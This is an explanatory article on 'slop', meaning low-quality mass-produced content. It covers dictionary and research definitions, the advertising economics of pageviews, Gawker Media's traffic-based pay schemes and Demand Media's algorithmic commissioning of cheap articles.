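# Low-quality AI-generated content and its precedents in online publishing before generative AI

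## What is "slop", and how does a web page make money?

Slop is low-quality content that a publisher produces in volume with little care for the reader. People now use the word mostly for AI-generated material, including the output of language models, which are AI systems that are trained on text and can write fluent prose on request. The practice is older than generative AI. From about 2003, publishers who relied on advertising found that they could make money from cheap, quickly produced writing that was often copied or unchecked, and for most of the next two decades people wrote it. The traditional name for this is hack work, which means writing done quickly for money, to a quota or formula, with little regard for quality.

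In May 2025 the Chicago Sun-Times printed an AI-generated summer reading list that credited real authors with books that do not exist. The programmer Simon Willison, who collects such cases on his blog, called it "classic slop". The newspaper had licensed the section containing the list from King Features, a syndication company, and nobody at the newspaper's owner had reviewed it.

A typical junk page before generative AI was a gallery showing what the cast of the television series *Buffy the Vampire Slayer* looks like now, with the answer a dozen clicks in, according to search consultant Jamie Indigo in Digiday's *AI slop myths, debunked*. Such galleries were a staple of made-for-advertising sites, which exist to display advertisements and carry content only to draw visits. Content farms, which are publishers that commission or generate very large numbers of cheap pages to attract visitors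 from search engines or feeds, worked in much the same way.

The gallery and the reading list each filled a space, and their publishers took little trouble over whether they were useful to readers. Their faults differ, because the reading list contained invented material while the gallery may well be accurate.

### Where the word came from

According to Merriam-Webster's *2025 Word of the Year* (2025), "slop" first meant "soft mud", in the 1700s. In the 1800s it came to mean food waste of the kind farmers give to pigs, and then rubbish in general. Li and Banks (2026), in *Defective, Amplified, Contested*, trace the word further back, to about 1400 and Old English terms for dung and slime.

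The word "slop" entered online culture well before AI did. In the 2010s, users of anonymous forums such as 4chan applied it to human-made films and other entertainment that they thought homogenized and lazily produced. The earliest example Li and Banks found in an archive of 4chan posts dates from February 2010, but the usage may be older.

People in online publishing may have used the word about themselves. When Willison praised it on the social network Mastodon as a new coinage, a reader replied that it was an old term from "the blog company days" of about 2015, when such firms churned out similar material, and that they used to make fun of each other for it. A further reply in the thread added that a program would write half of it. The reader had looked for a reference and found none, so this is only a recollection.

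After text-to-image systems such as Midjourney and Stable Diffusion became available in 2022, forum users began applying the label "slop" to AI-generated pictures, and the press followed. In *Word*, a posting to the American Dialect Society's mailing list, Garson O'Toole (2024) found a January 2024 example in *Rolling Stone*, where the journalist Robert Evans defined "synthetic information" as "the fancy term for AI-generated slop". Evans did not explain "slop", so he presumably expected readers to understand it.

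The term spread more widely that May. One Man and His Blog's *An unstoppable tide of server-generated slop* (2024) records a complaint on X that every Google search now began with "a wall of LLM slop", meaning the answers written by a large language model (LLM) that Google had started to place above some of its results. On May 6 an X user called deepfates predicted that "slop" would enter the dictionary as the term for unwanted AI content, as "spam" had for unwanted email. Two days later, Willison (2024) repeated the comparison in *Slop is the new name for unwanted AI-generated content* and defined the term. He wrote that not all AI-generated content is slop, just as not all promotional material is spam, but that it becomes slop when it is "mindlessly generated and thrust upon someone who didn't ask for it". His example was a Microsoft travel guide, which he took to be AI-generated, that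 listed the Ottawa Food Bank among the sights.

Willison later shortened this to content that is "both unrequested and unreviewed". Both tests concern the publisher's conduct rather than the prose. In The Guardian's *Spam, junk … slop?* (2024), he said he hoped the name would make clear that publishing unreviewed AI content was bad behavior, as "spam" had done for marketing emails. His wording limits slop to AI output. Without that limit, the two tests would also cover much human work, since a content-farm article that no editor read before publication is unreviewed in the same sense.

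Lexicographers recognized this sense of "slop" in 2025, and most of their definitions leave room for human writing. The Bookseller's *Cambridge Dictionary adds new definition for slop to reflect low quality content* reported that Cambridge's new sense is online content "of very low quality, especially when it is created by artificial intelligence", so human content can qualify too. Merriam-Webster, which made "slop" its word of the year that December, defines it as low-quality digital content "produced usually in quantity by means of artificial intelligence". It is not quite clear whether "usually" modifies "in quantity" or "by means of artificial intelligence"; on the second reading, human content qualifies. Australia's Macquarie Dictionary chose the narrower phrase "AI slop", as Deseret News' *Merriam-Webster’s Word of the Year for 2025 is a short, blunt one* (2025) noted. A newer related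 word, "slopaganda", excludes human work. Oxford University Press' *Slopaganda is the Oxford Word of the Year 2026* (2026) defines the winner, announced on December 1, as low-quality propaganda "produced using generative artificial intelligence" and widely distributed online.

### What researchers count as slop

A dictionary can leave "low quality" unexplained. Anyone who wants to measure slop has to say what it consists of, and the first serious attempt for text came from Shaib, Chakrabarty and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text*. They asked 19 people who worked in fields such as language technology, writing, linguistics and philosophy to define the word and list its marks, then sorted the answers into seven codes under three themes:

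- Information utility: density (how much the text conveys for its length) and relevance (whether it bears on the task).
- Information quality: factuality and bias, where "bias" includes a flat neutrality in places that call for a point of view.
- Style quality: structure (repetition and formula), coherence and tone.

Shaib and colleagues then had experienced copy editors try the scheme on news articles and short answers to search queries. The news articles included human-written ones and AI-written counterparts. Each editor first judged whether the whole text was slop, then marked the passages that showed any of the seven problems.

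The editors barely agreed on which articles were slop. On Cohen's kappa, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance, the three pairs of editors scored −0.12, 0.01 and 0.11. The researchers caution that kappa looks worse when one label is much rarer than the other, and the editors called only about a third of articles slop. But agreement was still between 0.07 and 0.21 on an alternative measure that allows for this. The editors agreed far more on which passages to highlight. In the news articles, between 64% and 80% of what one editor highlighted overlapped with another's highlights.

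Three professionals could object to much the same sentences in an article and still disagree about whether it was slop. The more passages an editor marked, the likelier the slop label (a correlation of 0.63), so the verdicts were not arbitrary, but people seem to have different thresholds. They also want different things from different texts. In news, the problems that best predicted the label were mostly ones of style and usefulness, while in short answers they were factual errors and poor structure. Any single percentage for how much of the web is slop therefore depends on whose threshold the counter used.

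None of the seven codes requires text to be machine-generated. Shaib and colleagues restrict their study to text that is, or seems to be, AI-generated, but they state that human writing can also read as slop, and one of their illustrations marks slop passages in a news article by a human writer. Among the several experts who discussed human slop, one described generic, wordy marketing copy, or rambling prose that needed heavy editing and never got it. This expert would excuse a first draft but objected to the "brazen publishing" of something that wastes a reader's time. Another said that rough notes and student writing may be a useful step toward something better. By these accounts, the fault lies in the decision to publish rather than in the text, which is also Willison's view.

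A second definition, from *Why Slop Matters* (Kommers, Duede and colleagues, 2026), starts from how slop is produced. Kommers and colleagues doubt that anyone will draw a clean line around slop, so they describe three family resemblances, features that typical cases tend to share. The first is superficial competence, a polished surface with little underneath, such as a work memo with good grammar and no substance. The second is asymmetric effort, meaning that the content took vastly less work to make than it would have taken without AI. The third is mass producibility, meaning that the content suits large-scale production and distribution. The paper goes on to argue that slop can have social and aesthetic value.

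Kommers and colleagues apply these three criteria only to AI-generated content. Without that restriction, a typical content-farm article from 2010 meets two of them, because it is grammatical but thin and is one of thousands. It doesn't meet the effort criterion, because a person still had to write it, however little they cared.

That difference in effort helps distinguish the two kinds of slop. A social media post that Willison quoted in March 2026 defines slop as whatever "takes more human effort to consume than it took to produce". The definition isn't limited to AI, but almost no original human prose would meet it, since even a careless writer takes longer to type 500 words than a reader takes to read them. Copied prose can meet it, because a person can paste in someone else's article in a few seconds, which takes less effort than reading it.

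Li and Banks instead studied how ordinary users talk about slop. They collected 516 posts and comments containing "AI slop" from six Reddit forums, dating from January 2023 to October 2025, and sorted them by theme. Users mainly complained about the content itself, including melted faces, cruelty to animals, nonsensical plots and false information. Others blamed the platforms for pushing the material at them, or described trying to get rid of it. A smaller group enjoyed it. From these themes, Li and Banks derive a working definition for images and video: "audience-contested, AI-generated content characterized by constitutional defects and enabled by platform logics". "Constitutional defects" are flaws in the content itself, and "platform logics" are the payment schemes and automated recommendations that make it worth posting.

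This definition excludes human work, and some users held to that distinction on principle. They rejected pictures because a machine had made them, even when they liked the message. One user conceded that even Elsagate, a notorious wave of disturbing children's videos on YouTube, had more "artistry and effort" than AI slop. The phrase "human slop" appears in the data, but Li and Banks read it as a way of blaming the people behind AI content. Because they collected only posts containing "AI slop", their data cannot show how often people call human work "slop".

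### How advertising pays for a page

None of these definitions explains why anyone publishes such material. Most of it exists to earn advertising revenue.

The basic unit is the pageview, one loading of one web page by one reader. When a reader opens a page, advertisements appear in spaces the publisher has left for them, often through an automated auction that takes a fraction of a second, and the publisher earns a small sum. Because the sums are so small, the industry measures revenue per thousand views, which is what a publisher earns from advertising each time its pages get 1,000 views. If a page carries five advertisements and each brings in $1 per thousand showings, the revenue per thousand views is $5. The figure varies with the subject, the reader's country and how many advertisements the publisher puts on the page.

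An article breaks even when its advertising income equals what it cost:

views needed = cost of the article ÷ revenue per view

Suppose an article costs $15 to produce and earns $5 per 1,000 views. It breaks even at 3,000 views, and at 10,000 views it has earned $50, a profit of $35. A reporter's article that cost $600 would need 120,000 views to break even at the same rate.

The formula does not include the quality of the writing. Quality can matter indirectly if it brings more readers or persuades them to return, and a publisher that sells subscriptions has to worry about that a great deal. A publisher that depends on one-time visitors has much less reason to. Its obvious options are to spend less on each article, get more views, or earn more from each view.

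The *Buffy* gallery is an example of getting more views. Spreading the pictures over twelve pages makes the gallery worse for readers, but it earns the publisher more because each reader who clicks through them all generates twelve pageviews. At that rate, 250 readers are enough to produce the 3,000 views that pay for a $15 article.

Volume also helps because a publisher can break even on a batch of articles without breaking even on each one. At half a cent a view, 100 articles that cost $15 each need 300,000 views between them, however those views are distributed. One article that catches on can pay for 99 that nobody reads. A publisher that cannot tell in advance which article will succeed therefore has a reason to produce a lot of them, and little reason to improve any one. If the cost per page falls far enough, even guessing wrong hardly matters. A page that cost five cents breaks even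 after ten views at the same rate. The Guardian described this situation in 2024, when it wrote that a "handful" of visitors could repay the cost of a slop page.

Some readers reach a site by typing its address or using a bookmark, but a cheaply made page on an unknown site gets few of these and relies on referral traffic, meaning readers who follow a link from another service. One main source is search engines such as Google, where the pages listed near the top get most of the clicks. A publisher can work out what people are searching for and commission pages to match, as Demand Media, one of the best-known content farms, did on a large scale. The other main source is social media feeds, which show readers posts they did not search for. An automated system known as feed ranking chooses and orders these posts, largely by predicted clicks, comments and shares.

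In both cases the reader decides whether to click based on a headline and perhaps a picture or a line of text. By the time the reader finds that the article is poor, the page has loaded and the publisher has earned its half a cent. Clickbait, a headline that withholds or exaggerates information to get a click, can therefore make money even when every reader leaves annoyed.

Slop also differs from ordinary spam in how it makes money. Someone who sends a spam email usually wants the recipient to buy something or hand something over, while a slop page can make money just from the reader's visit. Digiday describes made-for-advertising as the business model and slop as the content.

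### Four faults that "low quality" runs together

The phrase "low quality" covers at least four different failings. They have different causes, and a page can have one without the others.

Error is the plainest: the page states something false, as the Sun-Times list did. What the publisher saves is the cost of checking.

Copying spares a publisher the expense of original reporting. Rocky Moss, co-founder of the site-analysis company Deepsee.io, told Digiday that thousands of sites took stories from reputable news outlets and promoted them as their own, some using AI rewriting tools and others simply plagiarizing. Milder forms of copying overlap with aggregation, the practice of publishing a summary or rewrite of another outlet's story, with or without credit. A copied article may be accurate and well written if the original was.

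False authorship deceives readers about who is speaking. In publishing, it usually takes the form of a fake byline, the name of someone who does not exist or did not write the article. It also happens outside news sites. Over four months, researchers at the University of Zurich posted AI-generated comments in a Reddit debating forum, some with invented life stories, including one about a Hispanic wife and her immigrant parents. Willison called this "grade A slop", although the researchers had reviewed the comments before posting, so they should not have counted under his own test of "unreviewed". He was angry because a person who did not exist might have changed his mind.

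The remaining fault is emptiness. An empty page can be true, original and honestly signed, and still tell the reader almost nothing. This is the most common complaint about hack work and the hardest to pin down. A fact-checker can test a claim, software can compare two articles for copied sentences, and a reporter can try to telephone the author, but deciding whether a page is empty takes judgment. In the study by Shaib and colleagues, the editors agreed well on whether a text contained factual problems (0.75 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement), less well on whether it was thin for its length (0.55), and poorly on whether it was relevant (0.24). The study's seven codes do not include copying or false authorship. An editor who sees only the text cannot detect either, so a stolen article by a good reporter would pass as a good article.

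## How did blog networks pay their writers, and what did the pay do to the writing?

A blog network is a company that runs many blogs under shared management and sells advertising across them. Writers' pay is a large part of what an article costs the network, and the pay scheme affects how hard writers try to get their articles read. The best-documented example is Gawker Media, which Nick Denton founded in New York in the early 2000s. Its sites included Gawker (gossip), Gizmodo (gadgets), Wonkette (politics) and Valleywag (Silicon Valley). Staff regularly leaked company memos and Gawker Media published its traffic figures, so outsiders could work out what individual writers earned.

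### Payment by the post

Until about 2007, Gawker paid most of its bloggers $12 a post for twelve posts a day, or $144 a day, Vanessa Grigoriadis reported in a *New York* magazine passage reprinted in CBS News' *Pay For Performance*. Other networks paid less. Know More Media paid $5 to $7.50 a post, according to the Filipino blogger Abe Olandres in YugaTech's *Pageviews over RSS Feeds*. Weblogs, Inc., which published the gadget blog Engadget, had paid new bloggers $500 a month for 120 posts, or about $4.17 each, and deducted $4 for each post they missed.

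A flat fee per post rewards speed. The writer gets $12 whether ten people or 100,000 read the post, and a writer who spends a day reporting one story loses the fees for eleven others. Frequent posting had also succeeded commercially. Engadget had overtaken Gizmodo by publishing 24 posts a day when Gizmodo published a dozen, and Gawker had resolved not to let a rival outproduce it again.

By the end of 2007, Denton thought readers could not handle any more posts. On December 31, he and his managing editor, Noah Robischon, announced a new pay scheme in a staff memo, which Gawker's own Valleywag published. They wrote that the $12 fee had rewarded "mind-numbing frequency" and that a $200 rate for features had often encouraged writers to pad short items that were fine as they were. They now wanted material that other sites would link to, such as a secret memo, a spy photo or an exclusive.

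### Base pay plus a pageview bonus

From January 2008, each writer received a fixed monthly sum and could earn a bonus on top. Gawker gave every site a pageview rate, the number of dollars it would credit a writer for each 1,000 views of that writer's posts. A writer's pay for the month was the larger of two amounts:

base pay, or (pageviews ÷ 1,000) × pageview rate

A writer with base pay of $2,000 and a rate of $5 per thousand views had to get more than 400,000 views to earn a bonus. At 500,000 views, the writer earned $2,500, including a $500 bonus. Views of old posts counted but views of the home page did not, so writers had to get readers to click through to individual posts.

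This made minor posts much less attractive. When Gawker writer Alex Balk posted a joke about the change, Denton replied in the comments that such a self-indulgent item would struggle to get 1,000 views. The old scheme would have paid Balk $12 for the post. At the new rate of $5 per 1,000 views, it would need 2,400 views to earn him as much.

Denton and Robischon conceded in the memo that views of photo galleries were usually "junk", and that pageviews could overstate the value of low-quality items that hurt a site's reputation. They still used pageviews because they had no better measure, and they let each site's editor cancel the views on an inappropriate post.

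Base pay was less secure than the memo implied. In February 2008 Denton fired a writer, explaining that the job required about 670,000 views a month "to justify your advance". In *Blogonomics*, a series of posts on the economics of blogging, the financial journalist Felix Salmon pointed out that an advance is money the recipient has yet to earn, so a writer who never got a bonus was in effect in debt to the company.

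Another network, b5media, at first shared its revenue with its bloggers. A blogger received the first $100 that a blog earned each month and 40% of anything above that, so the writer of a blog that earned $600 received $300. Writers on such terms bear the risk of weak advertising sales as well as low traffic. According to Olandres, the network later switched to $50 for new bloggers plus $1.50 per 1,000 views. Jeremy Wright of b5media corrected him in the comments, putting the base at $50 to $250 and the traffic payment at up to $1.65. On Olandres' figures, a new blogger needed about 167,000 views to make $300. The rate per view was far below Gawker's, but b5media paid it from the first view and in addition to the base.

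### Why Gawker cut the rate

Gawker worked backward from a budget to set its rates. Denton told Salmon that the money for writers was roughly what remained of advertising revenue after the company's other expenses, and that he divided it among the sites according to their long-term potential. In mid-2008 the share for Gawker.com, the flagship site, was $30,000 a month. The company then divided this by the number of views it expected to pay for:

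rate per 1,000 views = monthly budget ÷ (expected monthly views ÷ 1,000)

The rate for the second quarter of 2008 was $6.50, at which $30,000 covers about 4.6 million views a month. The writers got far more than that. Salmon published what seven of them earned for the quarter, and dividing by the rate gives the approximate number of views behind each sum:

| Writer | Earned at $6.50 | Approximate views | Same views at $5.00 |
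|---|---|---|---|
| Richard Lawson | $29,850 | 4.6 million | $22,960 |
| Hamilton Nolan | $24,883 | 3.8 million | $19,140 |
| Ryan Tate | $20,296 | 3.1 million | $15,610 |
| Alex Pareene | $17,426 | 2.7 million | $13,400 |
| Sheila McClear | $14,063 | 2.2 million | $10,820 |
| Ian Spiegelman | $12,930 | 2.0 million | $9,950 |
| Nick Douglas | $5,840 | 0.9 million | $4,490 |
| Total | $125,288 | 19.3 million | $96,380 |

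Together they cost $41,763 a month, almost $12,000 over budget. Denton cut the rate to $5.00 for the third quarter. Robischon had calculated a rate of $4.15, so Denton could present $5.00 as generous, but Lawson would need 30% more views to earn the same amount.

Total traffic at Gawker.com had slipped from 51.1 million views in the first quarter to 49.4 million in the second. Denton said he had expected a much bigger fall because the first quarter was full of major celebrity and political stories. He cut the rate because traffic had beaten his forecast, even though the bonus was supposed to encourage that.

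The steepest cut had come that April at Valleywag, where the rate fell from $9.75 to $6.50. MediaShift reported this 33% cut as if it applied to the whole company, but Gawker.com's rate fell only 13% that quarter. Salmon pointed out that a writer whose rate drops by a third needs 50% more views to earn the same amount. Valleywag's total views had just risen by 34%, so even another quarter of the same growth would leave its writers worse off.

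Salmon quoted the political scientist Henry Farrell's argument that employees who work as hard as they can show their employer how much they can produce, the employer then lowers the piece rate, and a rational worker therefore holds back from the start. Economists call this the ratchet effect. Gawker's traffic gives no sign that its writers held back, since the company had a record 274 million pageviews that September, up 69% in a year. But the writers did resent the cuts. Jordan Golson of Valleywag called his workplace a "sweatshop" on the site and soon lost his job. He thought the post might have contributed but was not the only reason.

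That October, as the recession took hold, Denton announced that he would suspend the bonus from the start of 2009. In a memo that Valleywag published, he wrote that bonuses were costing about $50,000 a month and that a surge in traffic could be dangerous if advertising sales fell. Most writers would get a 5% rise in base pay at the same time. Salmon saw a more basic problem, which was that a viral post costs the company a large bonus but brings views that advertisers do not particularly value.

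### From pageviews to unique visitors

Gawker brought back its pageview bonus in July 2009 (Seward, 2009, *With ad revenue up 35%, Gawker Media returns to pageview bonuses*). Six months later, it switched from counting pageviews to counting unique visitors, so a reader who clicked through a twelve-page gallery counted once instead of twelve times.

Pageviews had proved too easy to inflate. Digiday's *Pageview Journalism Gets a Reset* reported that Gawker's editors had been resorting to galleries and clickbait headlines. In American Journalism Review's *The Pay-Per-Visit Debate* (2014), the journalism scholar Lucas Graves described a Brazilian banking portal that rewarded its writers for traffic in 2001. One writer there used a cruder method, clicking on his own stories over and over.

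The Awl's *Gawker Media Moves To Uniques* printed the January 2010 memo in which Denton announced the change. He argued that an exclusive that draws in newcomers is worth more than a "catnip slideshow" for existing readers. Each site now had a target for monthly US visitors, and its staff received a bonus proportional to how far the site exceeded it. The science fiction site io9, for example, had a target of 1.06 million. If it reached 1.2 million, or 13% more, its writers and editors would get an average bonus of 13%. The site's editor decided how to divide the bonus money and could use some of it as a bounty for, say, a spy photo.

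In *Memo to Gawker Media staff* that July, Denton (2010) credited "editorial flair" for a 38% rise in audience over the year. The June successes his editors described in their notes were more mixed. Gizmodo had updated its story about the iPhone 4's reception problems more than 60 times, using reports from readers. Deadspin, the sports site, had looked into whether the baseball player Pete Rose used an illegally altered bat. But Jezebel, the women's site, had one of its biggest hits with an item about Sarah Palin's breasts that it picked up from a smaller site and wrote in 20 minutes. Both kinds of post brought in new readers, so the new target rewarded both.

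### One writer a day on traffic duty

In January 2012 A. J. Daulerio, then editor of Gawker.com, set up a two-week trial in which one writer each day would do nothing but chase visitors while the rest worked on more substantial stories. He called this "traffic-whoring duty". According to *“Traffic whoring” or simply optimizing?*, by the sociologist Caitlin Petre (2022), his few rules banned photo galleries, pornography and racist posts.

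Nieman Lab, which covers the news business, collected Gawker's figures for the first week. Writers published about 14 posts a day each when on duty and about 1.3 on their other days. The quick posts averaged 54,958 views and the slower ones 59,920, so spending more hours on a post added very little traffic. Writers therefore drew roughly ten times as many views on a day on duty as on one of their other days. Hamilton Nolan's 3,800-word investigation of press junkets in Las Vegas got 30,242 views, while a post about an odd-looking Chinese goat got 46,358. These figures cover one week at one site and don't measure how many people kept returning to Gawker because of the longer pieces.

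The rota continued until April, when Daulerio hired Neetzan Zimmerman to do the job full-time. Nieman Lab's *What makes something go viral?* (2012) reported that Zimmerman wrote 13 or 14 posts a day, most of them a picture or video with a few lines of text, and drew two to five times as many pageviews as his most-read colleagues. Daulerio then took all ten full-time writers off traffic duty. When the interviewer asked whether a machine could do his work, Zimmerman laughed and said, "You could probably find a way to do that."

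### Working under the scoreboard

Petre was already studying how newsrooms use traffic data. For *The Traffic Factories* (2015), she did ethnographic research, through observation and long interviews, at three companies between 2011 and 2015. For several months she observed the offices of Chartbeat, whose software shows publishers how many people have each article open at that moment. At Gawker, she conducted 30 interviews and watched two sites' internal group chats for a total of five days. She also interviewed 20 people at The New York Times.

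At Gawker, a screen called the Big Board hung over the reception desk and listed the posts with the most readers at that moment. Another display ranked writers by the unique visitors they had brought in over 30 days, with red and green arrows showing who was falling or rising. Sites still earned bonuses for beating a visitor target. The company also compared each writer's salary with their traffic, and anyone whose pay stayed above $20 per 1,000 visitors for long risked dismissal. A writer paid $5,000 a month would have needed 250,000 visitors a month to stay within that limit.

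Staff told Petre that low traffic numbers made them feel "depressed" and "desperate". High numbers gave only brief relief, because the company based future targets on past traffic. Writers went back to subjects that had done well before, such as unhinged letters and friendships between animals of different species. They also published as often as possible, because they could not predict which posts would succeed. One writer compared this to buying more lottery tickets and admitted that it left no time for longer, reported features. By 2014, traffic pay was encouraging the constant posting that Denton had introduced it to discourage.

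In *The Experience of Working at Gawker*, a chapter of her report, Petre says some writers were disappointed to find that readers were lingering over a post. The number of people on a page rises if more people arrive or if each of them stays longer, so lingering meant that fewer new visitors had come than the total suggested.

The Times also used Chartbeat, but it had much less effect there than at Gawker. Times reporters could not see the figures, and the editors who could mostly used them to support decisions they had already made. The software alone evidently doesn't transform a newsroom. Gawker combined it with bonuses, public rankings and the threat of dismissal.

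Gawker's writers nonetheless told Petre that they felt free. Some had turned down jobs at older publications, or had taken one and then returned, because Gawker let them write what they wanted. Some found high traffic numbers reassuring after abuse from commenters. Petre cautions that people who found the system unbearable were unlikely to have joined or stayed.

### Did traffic pay make the writing worse?

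Choire Sicha, who left as editor of Gawker.com at the end of 2007, at first defended pageview pay because it "puts income in the hands of the worker" and meant writers would no longer depend on an editor's favor. Robischon and Denton made a similar case in their memo, citing a Wonkette guest editor who had made an extra $3,000 from one exclusive. Salmon thought this was weak evidence, because the guest editor had known the source for years and a staff writer could not count on such luck. By February 2008 Sicha had turned against the system. He wrote that it rewarded "crap" instead of merit, because an employer could publish crap all day and plenty of it would draw readers.

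Nieman Lab's *To grow, Gawker turns its attention to unique users* (2010) noted that a disproportionate share of Gawker's most popular posts contained original reporting. But no one can tell from a visitor count why people came. The network's biggest story of February 2012 was a Jezebel post about the publication of a photograph of Whitney Houston in her coffin. Sicha called the post decent media criticism, but he was sure that 324,000 new visitors hadn't come for that, and pointed out that the post reproduced the photograph.

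Critics mainly argued that pageview pay would lead writers to "pander, sensationalize" and sacrifice long-term value, as MediaShift put it in 2008. Emily Gould, an editor who quit Gawker over the scheme in November 2007, told an interviewer that it "really gets in your head", according to Utne Reader's *Gawker Gets Newsier; Snarky Backlash Inevitable* (2007). Gawker's history can't show whether the critics were right, because the company kept changing its editors, site designs and targets along with its pay.

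*Incentivizing Engagement* (Balbuzanov, Gars and colleagues, 2025) reports the best evidence, a five-month randomized trial that began in September 2017 at a Kenyan news site. In the trial, 72 freelance writers continued to receive 100 shillings (about $0.96) for each published article. Another 74 switched to payment by pageviews and earned nothing for an article that got fewer than 400. This resembles Gawker's move away from paying $12 a post, except that the Kenyan writers had no base pay.

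Writers on the pageview contract published 74% fewer articles, but each article got about three times as many views, and their total views rose by 107%. The site made more money and the writers earned 49% less. The share of their articles about politics rose by 33 percentage points, and the share about local matters fell by 19. Their articles also became more negative. Editors rated each article's accuracy, depth, impartiality and style without knowing which contract the writer had, and their ratings did not differ significantly between contracts. The trial overlapped with a disputed presidential election, which probably made political stories unusually rewarding.

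The fall in output is the opposite of what Petre saw at Gawker. Base pay may explain the difference. A salaried writer whose post failed could write another without losing pay, while a Kenyan freelancer might have worked for half an hour and received nothing. Output fell mostly among writers who disliked taking risks.

Sun and Zhu, in *Ad Revenue and Content Commercialization*, found a similar shift in topics after a Chinese portal began offering bloggers half of the ad revenue from their blogs in 2007. Across 4.4 million posts, the share of popular content on blogs that joined the program rose by about 13 percentage points relative to other blogs, partly because participants wrote more about the stock market, celebrities and salacious topics. The measured quality of their posts also rose. Bloggers chose whether to join, so the participants may have been more ambitious to begin with.

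The documented harms are therefore narrower than those the critics claim. Traffic pay changed what the Kenyan writers covered and how they wrote. At Gawker it made people anxious and, by their own account, left them less time for reporting. The claim that it also made articles less accurate or more likely to contain copied passages is an inference, because neither Petre nor Balbuzanov and colleagues counted errors or copied passages.

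### The retreat from traffic bonuses

Traffic-based pay was still spreading in early 2014. Gawker had just started Recruits, a program that paid new writers $5 per 1,000 unique visitors, up to $6,000 a month. One of the program's early successes was a history of the stealth bomber by a military aviation blogger. American Journalism Review (2014) reported that a local newspaper, the Savannah Morning News, was testing $100 bonuses for journalists who met personal traffic targets, and that Forbes, The Daily Caller and The Oregonian also tied some pay to traffic.

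Gawker reversed course within a year. In December 2014 Denton admitted to staff that the company had chased "viral stories that we would rather mock", as Digiday's *Nick Denton to Gawker staff* reported. The next month he replaced the traffic chart on the newsroom wall with a selection of the best stories and assigned a small group of senior editors to set each site's bonus by judging its work.

Other publishers had already lost enthusiasm for traffic bonuses. Digiday's *Publishers sour on traffic-based bonuses* reported that the blog group Curbed had dropped them after Vox Media bought it in 2013, and that BuzzFeed did not pay them to reporters. Curbed's founder, Lockhart Steele, a former managing editor of Gawker, thought that traffic pay had made sense when Gawker couldn't afford to pay every writer a full-time salary, but that Gawker had made a mistake by keeping it too long. Forbes still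 paid its outside contributors by traffic, but gave them more for a reader who returned than for a single click.

Gawker itself retreated only partly. *A Moment of Convergence on Metrics?*, another chapter of Petre's report, notes that the company kept the Big Board and the public view counts, and still calculated what each writer cost per 1,000 visitors. Tommy Craggs, the new executive editor, told Petre he was not worried about traffic plummeting, partly because years of incentives had trained writers to look for popular stories.

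In May 2026 Kotaku reported a harsher version of traffic pay at TheGamer, a gaming site owned by Valnet, which also owns Polygon, Collider and many other sites. Under new contracts, writers would earn $5 per 1,000 visits during an article's first 15 days, and nothing for an article that got fewer than 1,000. Gawker.com's writers had the same rate in the summer of 2008, when $5 was worth considerably more, and they still received base pay in months when their traffic was low.

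## How did content farms decide what to publish?

Demand Media, the best-known content farm, estimated what an article would earn before anyone wrote it, and normally commissioned it only if the estimate exceeded the cost. Gawker's writers, by contrast, mostly chose their own subjects and learned afterward how many people had read their articles. Demand Media started in 2006 in Santa Monica, California, and soon bought eHow, a site of how-to articles, and eNom, which registers domain names. By late 2009 it was publishing about 4,000 articles and videos a day.

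### From a search term to a title

Daniel Roth, who had written about the company for Wired, explained its method to WNYC Studios using the example of butterfly cakes. A program compared what people were searching for, how much advertisers would pay to appear beside those searches, and how much material on the subject already existed. For the words "cake" and "butterfly", advertisers were paying fairly high rates and there were few competing pages.

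A second program, the Knowledge Engine, then found longer searches containing the same words, such as "cake decorating, butterfly, free, how to make". Reason's *Where Can I Donate A Car In Dallas?* quotes other examples from Roth's article: "2009 Chevy Corvette" might lead to "cost of 2009 Corvette", and "shin splint" to "equine treatment shin splints". The program also considered how much advertising revenue similar titles had earned. Titles with "best" or "how to" did well, but those with "history of" were "ad poison".

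At the end of this process the company had a topic and a dollar figure, which it called the topic's lifetime value. Demand Media's *Form 10-K* for 2011, its annual report to the US securities regulator, gives the main ingredients of its forecasts as expected pageviews and advertising rates, and assumes that an article will earn money for five years. In outline, the calculation was:

predicted lifetime value = (expected views over five years ÷ 1,000) × expected revenue per 1,000 views

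This is the break-even calculation, made with forecasts instead of results. When someone asked Byron Reese of Demand Media for the company's most valuable topic, he immediately named "Where can I donate a car in Dallas?"

People then turned the search terms into a headline. A freelance proofreader, who earned eight cents a title, might come up with "How to Make Cake Decorating Butterflies", and another would change it to "How to Make Butterflies for Cake Decorating". Freelance writers claimed titles from a list and were usually paid about $15 for each article. A copy editor earned $2.50, or $3.50 by later accounts, for checking the article, which then appeared on eHow, on another of the company's sites, or on the site of a partner such as The Atlanta Journal-Constitution.

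Demand Media let editors choose subjects before it switched to an algorithm. Poynter (2009) reported that the algorithm's choices produced 4.9 times as much revenue per item as the editors' choices. Revenue doesn't show whether readers found the algorithm's choices more useful.

The method also led the company to avoid news. Roth said advertisers who bought keywords wanted to reach people about to buy something. Someone reading about country drives in Georgia may need new tires, but a political story gives advertisers no similar opportunity to sell something. News also goes out of date quickly, while people may search for cake decorations for years.

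### What a $15 article had to earn

With the title checks and copy editing, a $15 article cost about $17.70. Demand Media's own sites earned $10.69 per 1,000 views in 2009, so the article needed about 1,660 views to cover that cost. Over five years, that is less than one view a day. The calculation leaves out engineers, offices and other overheads, but it shows why the company could afford to publish articles on subjects as narrow as kosher restaurants in the Romanian city of Cluj-Napoca.

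Poynter reported in November 2009 that Demand Media expected revenue of $200 million that year and was paying $17 million to the people who made its articles and videos. That $17 million is too low for a full year at 4,000 items a day, which would produce 1.46 million items and cost $21.9 million at $15 each, before any editing. At $17.70 an item, $17 million pays for about 960,000 items, or 2,600 a day. The most likely explanation is that output grew during the year. VideoNuze's *Inside Demand Media's Content Factory* had earlier put output at 1,000 items a day.

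The $200 million figure also makes the farm look more lucrative than it was. Revenue for 2009 was $198.5 million, but $90.7 million of that came from registering domain names. Managing Greatness' *Demand Media* (2010) pointed out that the company's own websites brought in about $73 million. Payments to creators were therefore 9% of total revenue, but 23% of what those sites earned. The blogger worked for Answers.com, which competed with Demand Media in some areas, but the company's accounts support the $73 million figure.

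Demand Media reported a net loss every year from 2007 to 2011, including $22.5 million in 2009. These losses include the cost of businesses it had bought, so they don't prove that the articles were unprofitable. Before going public, the company disclosed an internal rate of return of 58% on articles from the third quarter of 2008, measured to June 2010. Managing Greatness suspected that the company had picked a flattering quarter, and the company warned investors not to expect the same return from other quarters.

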